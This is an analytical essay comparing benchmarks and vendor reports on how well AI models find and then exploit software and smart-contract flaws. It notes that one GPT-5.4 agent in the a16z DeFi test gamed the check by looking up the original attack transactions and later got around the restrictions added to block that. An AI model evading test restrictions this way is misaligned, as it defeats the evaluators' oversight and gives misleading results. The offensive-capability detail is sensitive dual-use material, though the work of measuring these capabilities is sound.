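|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 0 |

The first column mixes exploitation with discovery, because it includes successes through flaws other than the one supplied. GPT-5.5 had 90 of these and Mythos Preview had 69. Usually the agent found a more useful flaw near the one it was studying. Less often, it concluded that the supplied flaw couldn't be exploited and searched the software for another. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the agents can discover flaws unaided, though they note that an agent may already have information about flaws in old versions. The second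 column leaves these successes out, so it is better for comparison with a detection score.

Of the 369 successes in the second column, 69 survived the standard defences. The share was 29 percent for Mythos Preview, 18 percent for GPT-5.5, 6 percent for GPT-5.4 and zero for the four weakest models. As in ExploitBench, the ratio between the top two models grows under a stricter pass mark, from 1.1 in the first column to 2.1 in the last. Lee and Brumley consider success in ExploitGym's default setting, where the defences are off, roughly equal to control inside the sandbox on their own scale. "Code execution" can therefore be a much smaller achievement in one test than in the other.

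Which model leads also depends on the software. On kernel flaws alone, GPT-5.5 did better than Mythos Preview, exploiting 22 while Mythos Preview exploited 12. With defences on, GPT-5.5 exploited 8 and Mythos Preview 3.

Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of the 898 tasks, or 17.5 percent. This is its success rate on all the flaws it was given. Its rate on exploitable flaws is unknown, because Wang and colleagues don't have a working exploit for every task and acknowledge that some of the flaws may not be exploitable. All their runs together, including some six-hour runs, solved 239 tasks. Mythos Preview was still adding successes well after the first two hours, while Opus 4.6 had nearly stopped within 30 minutes, so the launch score understates Mythos Preview's ability more than Opus 4.6's.

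The AI judge is a smaller worry. Two of the researchers also labelled 58 of the attempts. A judge running on GPT-5.5 agreed with their labels on all 58, and one running on Claude Opus 4.6 agreed on 56. In the other two, Claude gave credit for an exploit of an unrelated flaw. Claude was the only judge for the Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 runs, so their scores may be slightly too high.

### Later ExploitGym scores

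Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports scores of 32.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Cyber and 48.5 percent for its successor, GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI researchers also used GPT-6 Cyber to develop exploits for 948 Linux kernel flaws. The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber* reports 42.4 percent for GPT-6 Astra, the general-purpose model on which OpenAI based GPT-6 Cyber. That is about 10 points higher than the score for GPT-5.6 Cyber, the earlier specialized model.

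These figures may not be comparable with the launch scores, because the scale seems to have changed. GPT-5.5 solved 13.4 percent of the tasks at launch, but Neowin gives it 25.95 percent in June 2026, and GPT-5.5-Cyber 39.5 percent. The newer GPT-5.6 Cyber has a lower score than GPT-5.5-Cyber, at 32.1 percent, yet OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that it did better on ExploitGym. A footnote there mentions a new internal implementation of the test, which probably explains the conflict. Comparisons between models scored at the same time are safer than comparisons across announcements, though OpenAI's figures still rest on the company's own testing.

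The same announcement includes two demanding exploitation tests that ranked the same two models in opposite order. GPT-5.6 Cyber beat GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model it was built from, on ExploitGym, but Sol did better on ExploitBench with the standard 300 turns. OpenAI points out that ExploitBench leaves more defences on and gives the agent less information about the flaw, and that the gap narrowed when both models had 600 turns. A study that correlated detection with exploitation across these two models would get opposite results depending on the test.

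A single model's scores can also differ widely between benchmarks. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reports that GPT-6 Cyber completed 95 percent of the tasks in RemoteExploitBench, which targets business software such as GitLab and PostgreSQL. That is nearly twice its ExploitGym score.

Cheng and colleagues also use a continuous scale, the total value of the funds an agent steals. In SCONE-bench, the agent must find a flaw in a smart contract (a program on a blockchain that can hold money) and exploit it to steal the funds in a simulation. On 12 contracts that attackers exploited in 2026, Mythos Preview took $35 million, about 75 percent more than the next model. Most of that lead came from its being the only model to exploit all 12, so a single valuable contract can change the score a great deal. The total indicates how much damage a model could do, but it is a poor measure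 of how often the model succeeds. Because the agent must both find and exploit the flaw, a low total could come from a failure at either task.

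## Studies that gave the same models both tasks

Some researchers have given the same models both detection and exploitation tasks, which makes the two scores easier to compare. In their results, a model's rank on detection is a poor predictor of its rank on exploitation. This doesn't establish that the skills are separate, because in each study the scores on at least one task are too low, too high or too noisy to rank the models well.

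### BountyBench's 40 bounties

Zhang and colleagues built BountyBench, the source of the project-deletion flaw described earlier, from 25 open-source systems. It contains 40 flaws that had each earned someone a bug bounty (a reward for reporting a flaw) of up to $30,485. The team wrote and checked a working exploit and a repair for every flaw, so a perfect exploitation score is possible, which is not certain in ExploitGym.

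The benchmark has three tasks. In Detect, the agent receives the codebase, a running copy of the software and any user accounts it needs, but no hint about the flaw. In Exploit, it also receives the bounty report and the check that the tester will run. In Patch, it receives details of the flaw and must repair the code.

The name "Detect" is misleading, because the task requires the agent to both find a vulnerability and write a working exploit for it. An exploit passes if it succeeds on the vulnerable software and fails on a copy in which the testers have repaired a known flaw. It also passes if it disrupts the running system in a way the testers monitor, such as making the server unavailable. An agent that finds the missing ownership check and explains it perfectly gets no credit if its exploit doesn't work.

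Zhang and colleagues tested three commercial coding agents and five agents that combined different models with the team's own simple scaffold. Each agent had up to three attempts at each task. One task is worth 2.5 percentage points of an agent's score.

| Model | Scaffold | Detect | Exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Codex CLI | 12.5% | 47.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Custom | 5.0% | 67.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Code | 5.0% | 57.5% |
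| o4-mini | Codex CLI | 5.0% | 32.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Custom | 2.5% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Custom | 2.5% | 37.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | Custom | 0% | 55.0% |
| o3 | Custom | 0% | 37.5% |

Together, the agents passed 13 of 320 Detect tasks and 150 of 320 Exploit tasks. The contrast was clearest for GPT-4.1, which exploited 22 of the 40 flaws when it had the report and none when it had to find them first. Since it could write exploits for those 22, it probably failed on them in Detect mostly because it didn't find the flaws.

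But the bounty reports also list steps, often unclear or incomplete, for reproducing the flaw. An agent that follows these steps gets help with writing the exploit as well as finding the flaw, so the Exploit column overstates what the agents could do if they knew only the flaw's location and cause.

Models from early 2025 scored as high as 67.5 percent on BountyBench, while most of the 2026 models in ExploitBench never ran their own code in V8. The choice of flaws also helps explain this difference. Many of BountyBench's flaws let a user read a forbidden file, delete someone else's data or crash a server, so triggering the flaw is often most of the attack.

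### The correlation in BountyBench

Zhang and colleagues do not report a correlation between the two columns, but the rho calculated from the table is 0.24. This is weak evidence because seven of the eight agents passed at most two Detect tasks, so luck on a single flaw can move an agent several places in the ranking. If the GPT-4.1 agent had passed two Detect tasks instead of none, rho would be 0.46. If each model is counted only once, with its scores averaged where it appears in two scaffolds, rho is −0.03.

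Zhang and colleagues also estimated how much the scores would change with a different sample of systems and flaws. Only Codex CLI with o3 had a Detect score reliably above zero. On Exploit, no agent was reliably better than any other. Because neither set of scores can reliably rank the agents, the correlation between them is uninformative.

The study's best-known finding also leaves the question open, because it compares repairing known flaws with exploiting them and doesn't measure how well the agents detect unknown ones. The commercial coding agents repaired about 90 percent of the flaws but exploited only 32.5 to 57.5 percent, which Zhang and colleagues report as an imbalance between offence and defence. Their measure of defence is the Patch task, in which the agent already has a description of the flaw.

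The transcripts suggest one reason a good detector could still be a poor exploiter. The custom agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the best Exploit score, and in 20 of its 27 successful runs it tried its exploit on the running software before submitting. In one task, it found by doing this that its account lacked a permission the bounty report had assumed, so it changed its plan. The agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a similar first version but submitted it untested and failed. Exploitation depends heavily on testing and correcting one's own work, which isn't measured by a test that requires only a verdict on a piece of code.

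### How hints change the Detect score

BountyBench includes versions of Detect that give the agent increasing amounts of information. At the lowest level, the agent gets no hint. At the next, it gets the general type of weakness from MITRE's catalogue, such as CWE-639 for the deletion flaw. At the third, it also gets the title of the bounty report, which for that flaw mentions deleting any organization's project. At the highest, it gets the full report, which makes the task the same as Exploit. The agent has to produce a working exploit at every level, so the change in its score reflects how much the information helps.

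Zhang and colleagues value the agents' successes by adding up the rewards that human researchers received for reporting the same flaws. Together, the eight agents earned $9,700 without hints and $18,705 when told the type of weakness. Six agents did better with this hint, including GPT-4.1, which went from nothing to $2,400. The agents with o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse. Because the rewards vary widely, one valuable flaw can change an agent's total considerably. The number of successes is a steadier measure, and once the agents also had the title, all eight had success rates reliably above zero.

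These results suggest that finding the flaw was the main obstacle for these agents. The improvement from the title is better evidence for this than the jump to the full report, because a title describes roughly what is wrong but not how to carry out the attack. The full Exploit task also provides the attack steps, the tester's check and details such as the identity of the project to delete.

Memory seems to have played only a small part. Across all versions of Detect, the agent mentioned a flaw's public catalogue number in 192 runs and got it right in 49. Only three of those 49 runs succeeded, and in all three the title had supplied the number. Of the $9,700, $7,920 came from flaws that became public after the model's training data ended.

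### EVMBench and its re-evaluation

Smart contracts are convenient for testing both skills. A tester can run a private copy of the blockchain, let an agent attack it and check who ends up with the funds. OpenAI, the investment firm Paradigm and the security firm OtterSec used this approach in EVMBench, which they released in February 2026. It contains 120 flaws from 40 codebases on Code4rena, a site where independent auditors compete to find flaws.

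In EVMBench's Detect task, the agent writes a report on a codebase but doesn't have to write an exploit, and a language model checks which of the listed flaws the report identifies. In the Exploit task, the agent attacks contracts on a local blockchain, normally without being told what the flaw is. The exploitation task therefore usually includes detection, whereas in BountyBench the detection task includes exploitation. In both benchmarks, this overlap should raise the correlation between detection and exploitation scores, because an agent that is good at the shared skill does better on both tasks.

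EVMBench tested 14 configurations, each a model with a particular scaffold and settings. The best scores were 45.6 percent on Detect and 72.2 percent on Exploit, which covers only a selected subset of the flaws. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) repeated the test with 26 configurations on Detect and 15 on Exploit. The Exploit tasks contain 24 flaws, and agents get partial credit for taking part of the target funds. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Detect score, 47.5 percent, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best Exploit score, 61.1 percent.

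All 15 configurations in the Exploit test were also in the Detect test. Eight of them are GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex, each at four settings for how long the model reasons. The table averages each model's results across those settings so that each model counts once. It leaves out a second version of Gemini 3.1 Pro that had custom tools.

| Model | Detect | Exploit | Rank on Detect | Rank on Exploit |
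|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.5% | 58.3% | 1 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.0% | 32.0% | 2 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.8% | 36.1% | 3 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.2% | 61.1% | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 26.7% | 26.7% | 5.5 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.7% | 29.2% | 5.5 | 7 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 24.2% | 44.7% | 7 | 4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.7% | 45.8% | 8 | 3 |

Peng and colleagues compare the rankings but don't calculate a correlation. The ranks in the table give a Spearman's rho of 0.13, after allowing for the tie. The same calculation for the 15 separate configurations gives −0.19. Much of the difference comes from the version of Gemini 3.1 Pro with custom tools, which ranks second of the 15 on Detect and fourteenth on Exploit.

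In the table's most striking reversal, Gemini 3 Pro found less than half as many flaws as its successor but scored higher on exploitation. Peng and colleagues conclude that a model's rank on one task doesn't predict its rank on the other. They suggest that exploitation may depend more on constructing transactions precisely, and detection more on understanding code broadly. This explanation is plausible, but the data are too weak to establish it.

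### Why neither correlation differs reliably from zero

The first limit is the small number of models. With eight unrelated models, chance alone would produce a rho beyond about ±0.74 one time in twenty, and the observed value of 0.13 is far below that. It is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from roughly −0.6 to 0.8. For 15 unrelated configurations the threshold would be about ±0.52, but these configurations are related, so their rho of −0.19 is even less informative than a sample of 15 suggests. Single models also have a large effect. Without Gemini 3 Pro, the correlation among the remaining seven models rises from 0.13 to 0.31.

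The scores are also noisy, because Peng and colleagues ran most configurations only once. If the flaws are treated as independent, the typical chance error is about 4 percentage points for a Detect score near 30 percent and about 10 points for an Exploit score near 40 percent, which is based on only 24 flaws. Several gaps between Exploit scores are smaller than that. Such random errors tend to pull a correlation toward zero, even when the underlying skills are closely related.

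Peng and colleagues also ran eight configurations on a second detection test, made from recent attacks and described below. Their ranks on the two detection tests have a correlation of only 0.36. If two tests of the same skill agree this weakly, a correlation of 0.13 between detection and exploitation can't show that those are different skills. But the 0.36 depends heavily on one model, and leaving out Gemini 3.1 Pro raises it to 0.79.

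Among the eight configurations that took both of these detection tests, GLM-5 moved from last place to second-last. Peng and colleagues describe the rankings as unstable and note that GLM-5 rose from 25th place to 7th, but the first rank was out of 26 configurations and the second was out of eight. Gemini 3.1 Pro's fall from second place to last is real, although it too rests on a single run per task.

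The Detect score also measures only recall, so an agent's rank may partly depend on how much it reports. Reporting more can't raise its Exploit score, because only the movement of funds counts. The two tasks cover different sets of flaws, with 120 in Detect and 24 in Exploit. A model that is good at the types of flaw in the Exploit set will do well at exploitation even if it isn't a good auditor in general.

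### The dispute over the bottleneck

EVMBench concludes that "discovery, not repair or transaction construction, is the primary bottleneck". Peng and colleagues say their results contradict this. If EVMBench is right, models that get better at finding flaws would also become better attackers, without any improvement in exploit writing.

The main evidence that finding vulnerabilities limits agents more than exploiting them comes from an EVMBench experiment in which hints raised an agent's Exploit score from 65.2 to 95.7 percent. Because the agent nearly always succeeded with hints, it must already have been able to carry out most of the attacks but lacked the information the hints provided.

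Peng and colleagues also report more detailed figures for GPT-5.2, which weaken this argument. The model scored 62.5 percent without hints, 76.4 percent when told which mechanism was broken, and 95.8 percent when also given hints about the grading. The hint about the mechanism, which resembles the result of a successful search, added about 14 percentage points, and the grading hints added about 19. Knowing how the tester grades an attack may help an agent direct the attack, so the whole rise can't be attributed to discovery.

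The argument about exploitation is based on a new set of 22 attacks. Each took place after mid-February 2026, caused a financial loss and exploited a single serious flaw. On the detection task, the best configuration, Claude Opus 4.6, found 13 of the 20 flaws it was graded on, or 65 percent. The weakest configuration found 30 percent.

Peng and colleagues then asked five agents to exploit the same contracts. Each agent received a copy of the blockchain as it stood one block before the real attack and had six hours per incident. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent ended with a profit. None of the 110 attempts succeeded. In the earlier detection test, the same five models had found the flaw in 52 of 103 graded cases, although Gemini 3.1 Pro had custom tools in that test.

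The agents received no hints in the exploitation test, so a failure could still mean that they didn't find the flaw. But in six of the 22 incidents, at least seven of the eight configurations had found the flaw in the detection test. Five agents attacked the contract in each of these six incidents, and all 30 attempts failed. An agent may have missed a flaw in its exploitation run that it reported in its detection run, but that is unlikely to have happened 30 times, so something other than finding the flaw was the obstacle in these incidents.

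It is less clear what that obstacle was, because the exploitation test differed from EVMBench's in several ways at once. The agents had to read the current state of other contracts, obtain the tokens needed for the attack and finish with a profit, whereas EVMBench places its contracts on a fresh local blockchain and gives partial credit. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the stricter conditions account for part of the gap. The most common problems they observed were that agents knew too little about the other contracts involved, gave up after failed transactions and failed to combine the many steps of a profitable attack. These are problems with exploitation in a realistic setting, and an agent might avoid some of them on a simpler copy of the same contract.

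Two experiments would help separate the explanations. Researchers could describe the flaw in each of the 22 incidents to the agents and see whether any attacks then succeed. They could also test agents on EVMBench's older flaws under the stricter conditions to see how much those conditions alone lower the score.

#### Contamination

About 36 of EVMBench's 40 codebases come from contests that ended before August 2025, so the models may have seen the audit reports in training. They could not have seen reports of the 22 incidents, which happened after every model tested was released. The best Detect score was 65 percent on the incidents, compared with 47.5 percent on EVMBench. If memory had produced most of the success on EVMBench, the models should have scored lower on the incidents.

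That comparison is imperfect, since each incident has only one flaw and several were easy to spot. It still suggests that the models do not rely only on memory to detect flaws. No such comparison is possible for exploitation, because the new flaws and the stricter conditions were introduced at the same time. Peng and colleagues say they have no direct evidence of memorization.

#### Disputed labels

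EVMBench's list of flaws comes from human auditors' contest reports, and some of those flaws may never have been exploited. Peng and colleagues warn that the descriptions may contain errors. An agent also gets no credit for finding a real flaw that the auditors missed. Both problems can make discovery look harder than it is, and they affect Detect much more than Exploit, where the tester checks the funds.

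The new incidents are better in this respect, because an attacker has already shown that each flaw is real. GPT-5, which compares the reports with the list, is a small source of error. When tested on 120 deliberately wrong reports, it accepted three, and two newer models accepted one each.

#### What the evidence favours

Both findings hold for the conditions tested. On selected flaws in a simple local setting, agents can carry out most of the attacks once they have enough help, so finding the flaw is a large part of the difficulty. On contracts in real use, agents failed even where nearly all of them could identify the flaw. Which step is harder for a model therefore depends on the flaw, the surrounding system and what the tester counts as success.

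The result of 0 in 110 also applies to the models available in early March 2026. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on all 12 of the 2026 contracts in SCONE-bench, so failure on recent attacks is not a lasting limit. An inconsistency also gives some reason to doubt how carefully Peng and colleagues reported their test. Their setup description lists Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 among the eight configurations for detection on the incidents, but the results show additional settings of GPT-5.3-Codex instead. Two of the researchers have ties to BlockSec, a blockchain security company that may benefit from the conclusion that human auditors are still necessary.

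### Forescout's tests in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, the security company Forescout tested a much wider range of 50 models, including commercial models, open models and "underground" models promoted on criminal forums. In two detection tasks, the model had to identify a particular flaw in a short piece of code. In two exploitation tasks, it had to help produce a working exploit for a small vulnerable program. The failure rates were 48 and 55 percent on the detection tasks, and 66 and 93 percent on the exploitation tasks.

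These percentages show that the exploitation tasks were harder, but not whether the same models did well on both kinds of task. For example, 52 percent of the models passed the easier detection task and 34 percent passed the easier exploitation task. Given those figures, it's possible that every model that passed the exploitation task also passed the detection task, or that none did.

In 2026 Forescout repeated the four tasks with eight models. All eight passed both detection tasks, four produced the simpler exploit and two produced the harder one. Forescout presents this as a year of rapid progress from the earlier failure rates. The progress is real, but the choice of models exaggerates it. Forescout tested successors to the best models of 2025 and others that did well on outside benchmarks, and it dropped the underground models, which had performed poorly. The exploitation tasks, however,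 were harder in 2026 because an agent had to succeed alone, without a researcher working with it step by step as in 2025.

Forescout also gave the 2026 models the harder detection task of finding a serious flaw in the codebase of OpenNDS, a program that manages login pages on public Wi-Fi networks. Each model had five runs.

| Model | Short detection tasks passed (of 2) | Exploitation tasks passed (of 2) | OpenNDS runs that found a serious flaw (of 5) |
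|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| GLM-5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Qwen3.5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2 | Refused | 0 |

### Can a model exploit without detecting?

No model failed at detection on the short tasks of 2026, so none wrote an exploit after failing at it. For comparison, Forescout republished the results of five models from 2025. Two of these, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini, came closest on the short tasks to being able to exploit but not detect. Both produced the two exploits with a researcher's help, although each gave only a partly correct answer on one detection task.

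The OpenNDS results are clearer. Kimi K2.5, one of only two models to produce both exploits, reported only false positives in all five of its OpenNDS runs. GLM-5 wrote one exploit and also reported only false positives there. DeepSeek v3.2 found a real flaw in OpenNDS but produced no working exploit. Overall, two of the four models that wrote a working exploit found no real flaw in OpenNDS, and one of the three that found a real flaw wrote no working exploit.

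These reversals, however, compare results on different software. The exploitation tasks use tiny programs whose flaws are easy to locate, so Kimi K2.5 never had to exploit a flaw that was hard to find. Apart from one that refused, the models that failed the simpler exploitation task had identified the flaw and could crash the program. On these small programs, models tended to reach the stages of the chain in order, as expected from ExploitBench's steps.

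Five runs are also too few to separate most of the models on OpenNDS. A model with a one-in-five chance of finding the flaw in each run would still miss it in all five about a third of the time. Excluding GPT-5.3-Codex, which refused the exploitation tasks, the rank correlation between the number of exploits and the number of successful OpenNDS runs is 0.28. With seven models and many ties, that is no better evidence than the 0.24 from BountyBench.

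The models may also have recalled some of the flaws from training rather than discovered them. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek v3.2 each identified an OpenNDS flaw that had been public since 2023. All three gave it a different memory type from the one Forescout had found in its own analysis, and Forescout notes that the models' answer matches the public record of the flaw. The best evidence of real discovery is another flaw that Claude Opus 4.6 found in one run and Forescout's researchers had missed in their manual analysis.

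When each 2025 model was compared with its 2026 successor, the newer model did better at detection in all five pairs, but only the newer Claude model did clearly better at exploitation. The newer DeepSeek and Qwen models went from failing both detection tasks to passing both, but still couldn't produce a working exploit. Gemini 3 Pro produced one exploit on its own but failed the harder one, which its predecessor had managed with help. The newer models had no such help, and some were much larger than the ones they replaced, so this isn't a clean measure of progress. It does show that detection on short code can improve greatly while the exploitation score barely changes.

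### Range restriction

The correlation between two skills depends on how much the models differ as well as on how closely the skills are linked. In a sample with both very weak and very strong models, the strong ones will probably lead on both tests, and the correlation will be high. If all the models are nearly equal, small differences and chance determine their order, and the correlation will be low, which statisticians call range restriction.

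For example, taller adults tend to be better at basketball. Among professionals, who are nearly all tall, height is a much weaker predictor of who is best, though being tall still helps.

For an ordinary linear correlation, a standard formula gives the size of the effect when researchers select models by their detection scores:

*r* in the narrow group = *r* × *u* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*² × *u*²)

Here *r* is the correlation in the wide group, and *u* is the spread of detection scores in the narrow group divided by their spread in the wide group. The formula assumes a linear relation with the same scatter everywhere. If the correlation across all models is 0.8, it falls to 0.55 among models whose detection scores are half as spread out, and to 0.32 among models whose scores are a quarter as spread out. A researcher would need about 75 models to have a good chance of distinguishing a correlation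 of 0.32 from zero, but the studies above have at most eight distinct models in each comparison.

Forescout's results show the most extreme case of this effect. The five models from 2025 range from complete failure to near success, and their detection and exploitation scores have a rank correlation of 0.91 if a partly correct answer counts as half a point. The eight models from 2026 all have perfect scores on the short detection tasks, so no correlation with those tasks can be calculated. The five older models are a very small, selected sample, so 0.91 is not a reliable estimate, but the results show that the same tasks can produce a very strong correlation in one group of models and none that can be calculated in another.

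A test that is too hard gives models similar scores, as does one that is too easy. In BountyBench, the Detect scores are clustered near zero, and in the 22 blockchain incidents, every exploitation score is zero.

Range restriction probably also lowered the correlation in the re-evaluation of EVMBench. All eight models in the table were released within five months of one another. The original EVMBench study included two older models, o3 and GPT-5, which Peng and colleagues left out. According to Paradigm, the best exploitation scores on critical flaws had risen from less than 20 percent to more than 70 percent as models improved. Older models would therefore probably have added low exploitation scores, which would have raised the correlation if those models were also poor at detection.

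Even so, the wide sample wouldn't be the correct one for every purpose. Someone choosing an auditing tool from the leading models on sale needs to compare only those few models, rather than 75. A low correlation among them would be useful to know about, because the best model for finding flaws might not be the most dangerous one for exploiting them. But a precise score for each model is still missing, and getting one requires more flaws and repeated runs.

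## How often found bugs become working exploits

In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the investment firm a16z published results that bear on how often a single model turns the bugs it finds into working exploits. The number of exploits rose from two in March to 948 in October. Better models explain some of that rise, but the targets, defences and budgets also changed, and the companies checked most of the results themselves.

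### Claude Opus 4.6 on Firefox

Anthropic first had Claude Opus 4.6 reproduce known flaws in old versions of Firefox. It reproduced many, but Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues acknowledge in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (2026) that it may have seen some in training. Anthropic then asked the model to search the current version, starting with the part that runs JavaScript. Within twenty minutes it reported a memory flaw, which three Anthropic researchers confirmed. By the time they had submitted that flaw to Mozilla, the model had produced fifty more inputs that crashed the browser.

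Over two weeks, Anthropic scanned nearly 6,000 files and sent Mozilla 112 reports. These included 22 vulnerabilities, 14 of which Mozilla rated as high severity. According to Anthropic, 22 is more than all sources together reported in any single month of 2025. Mozilla assessed the reports and has fixed most of the problems, so it has independently confirmed the discoveries, but the exploit counts come from Anthropic alone.

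In the exploit test, the model had to read and write a file on the target system, as an attacker would. It succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, which cost about $4,000 in total, or $2,000 per working exploit. Anthropic estimated that finding a flaw cost about a tenth as much. The test environment lacked some defences, including the browser's sandbox, which limits the damage when an attacker takes over part of the browser. Against a normal copy of Firefox, an attacker would have needed another exploit to escape the sandbox.

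Two successes in several hundred attempts is a rate of 1 percent or less per attempt. The rate per flaw is higher because the model tried each flaw many times. If the two exploits used different flaws, the model exploited 9 percent of the 22 flaws. But Anthropic later said the test covered the flaws in the JavaScript engine, without saying how many of the 22 those were.

The number of attempts has a large effect on the rate per flaw. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then after *n* attempts:

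chance of at least one exploit = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Suppose Anthropic spread 300 attempts evenly over 22 flaws, or about 14 attempts per flaw. With *p* at 2/300, the formula gives a conversion rate of 9 percent. With 140 attempts per flaw, the same model would reach 61 percent. Real flaws differ, and some may be impossible to exploit, so extra attempts would help less than this. Still, more attempts can raise the conversion rate without any improvement in the model.

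### Mythos Preview on the same Firefox flaws

A month later Anthropic repeated the exploit test with Claude Mythos Preview. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 181 working exploits. In 29 more cases the model gained control of the registers, where the processor holds the values it is working on, but did not complete an exploit. The test environment again lacked the browser's sandbox and other extra defences.

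Anthropic doesn't give the cost or the number of attempts, so readers can't calculate a success rate. But extra attempts are unlikely to explain the increase. At Opus 4.6's success rate, 181 exploits would have required about 90 times as many attempts as Anthropic made in March, or roughly 27,000 if it made 300 then. If the count is correct, Mythos Preview is much better at this task.

Mythos Preview must have exploited some flaws more than once to reach 181 exploits, because Opus 4.6's search produced only 112 reports and the test used only the flaws from one part of the browser. All 181 could come from a few easy flaws, so the share of flaws the model can exploit may have risen much less than the number of exploits.

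Mythos Preview was also working on flaws that another model had found, so the test doesn't measure how often it can exploit flaws it finds itself. The result still weakens the case that Opus 4.6 helps only defenders, because anyone with an unpatched flaw that Opus 4.6 found but couldn't exploit can give it to a stronger model.

### What Mythos Preview did with its own finds

Another Anthropic test better compares how the two skills changed. Each model made one attempt at each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects. Anthropic graded the worst crash from each attempt on a five-level scale, from a basic crash to full control over what the program does next.

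Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 each reached the lowest level 150 to 175 times, the second level about 100 times and the third once. Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes at the lowest two levels, a handful at the next two and ten at the top level, full control, which neither older model reached. The number of crashes rose two- to fourfold, depending on whether Anthropic's lowest-level count for the older models already includes their second-level crashes. Exploitation improved more than discovery here, although fewer than 2 percent of Mythos Preview's crashes gave full control.

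The individual flaws that Carlini and colleagues describe had equally mixed outcomes. Mythos Preview found the 17-year-old FreeBSD flaw that AISLE later used in its test, and wrote an exploit that gives an attacker full control of a server over the internet. The OpenBSD flaw lets an attacker crash a machine. Anthropic's researchers expected one flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, to be hard to exploit. The model failed to produce a working exploit for another flaw, in software that runs virtual machines.

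The FreeBSD case also shows why conversion rates are hard to interpret. Carlini and colleagues say that from the source code alone they might have judged the flaw unexploitable, because a standard defence seemed to block any exploit. Only the attempt to exploit it showed that the defence did not apply. When a model fails to exploit a flaw, the tester often can't tell whether the model lacked the skill or no exploit exists.

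Several thousand scans of the Linux kernel found a number of flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network, but Mythos Preview exploited none of them. It did better at local privilege escalation, in which someone who already has an ordinary account on a machine gains root, the administrator's full control. Anthropic has nearly a dozen examples in which the model combined two to four flaws into one working exploit. Such chains complicate the count because a tester could record a chain of four flaws as one success or four.

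Anthropic also gave Mythos Preview 100 known Linux kernel flaws from 2024 and 2025. The model picked out 40 that looked exploitable, and more than half of its attempts on those succeeded, so its success rate across all 100 may be only a little over 20 percent. Memory may have helped, because in a few cases the model referred to published guides to exploiting the same flaw. The two exploits that Anthropic describes in detail require a permission that is disabled on most hardened machines.

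Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic withheld the details of nearly all the flaws because maintainers had fully repaired fewer than 1 percent of them when it published the results. It instead published cryptographic hashes of some reports and exploits. Readers can later use the hashes to confirm that Anthropic already had the documents, but until then the hashes don't show whether the exploits work.

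### Price manipulation on Ethereum

In price manipulation, an attacker briefly distorts an asset's price and profits from a service that relies on that price. Recognizing that a price can be manipulated is often much easier than planning a profitable attack. In *Can AI agents actually pull off DeFi exploits?*, Park and Gleason used 20 past incidents on the Ethereum blockchain to test whether an agent could do both.

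Park and Gleason, who work for a16z, used OpenAI's coding agent Codex with GPT-5.4. For each incident, they gave the agent the contract's address and a copy of the blockchain from the relevant time, and asked it to find the price-manipulation flaw and write an exploit. An attempt succeeded if it made more than $100 in profit on the copy.

The agent first succeeded on 10 of the 20 incidents, but Park and Gleason found that it had used a public data service to look up later transactions, including the original attack, and had worked from those. When they cut off access to later data and reran the test, it succeeded on only 2. In one case it got around the new restrictions and read the original attack again, so they closed that route too. They don't say whether any of the published scores predate this second fix.

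They then wrote procedures for the agent based on an analysis of the same 20 incidents. The procedures covered every type of flaw in the test and included templates for several kinds of attack. With these procedures, the agent succeeded on 14 of the 20 incidents (70 percent). Since the procedures came from the test cases, this score shows what the agent can do with nearly complete guidance, not how well it would do on new incidents.

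Park and Gleason report that the agent had correctly identified the flaw in every failed run. Sometimes it assembled most of the attack but missed a step needed to make it profitable. In other runs it chose the right plan but underestimated the profit and gave up. Park and Gleason at first required a profit of $10,000, which the agent often decided was out of reach, even for incidents that had cost victims more than $1 million. When they lowered the requirement to $100, the agent persisted longer and succeeded more often. Some of its failures therefore came from poor estimates of profit rather than an inability to carry out the attack.

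Park and Gleason conclude that finding a flaw and exploiting it are qualitatively different capabilities, and that the complexity of the attacks held the agent back more than a lack of knowledge. The results support the first claim for this type of flaw, though the task was easier than real discovery because the testers named the contract and the type of flaw. The second claim is harder to accept. Written guidance added 12 successes and left 6 failures, so most of what the agent lacked was knowledge that people could write down. It already understood the flaw but needed to know how to carry out the attack.

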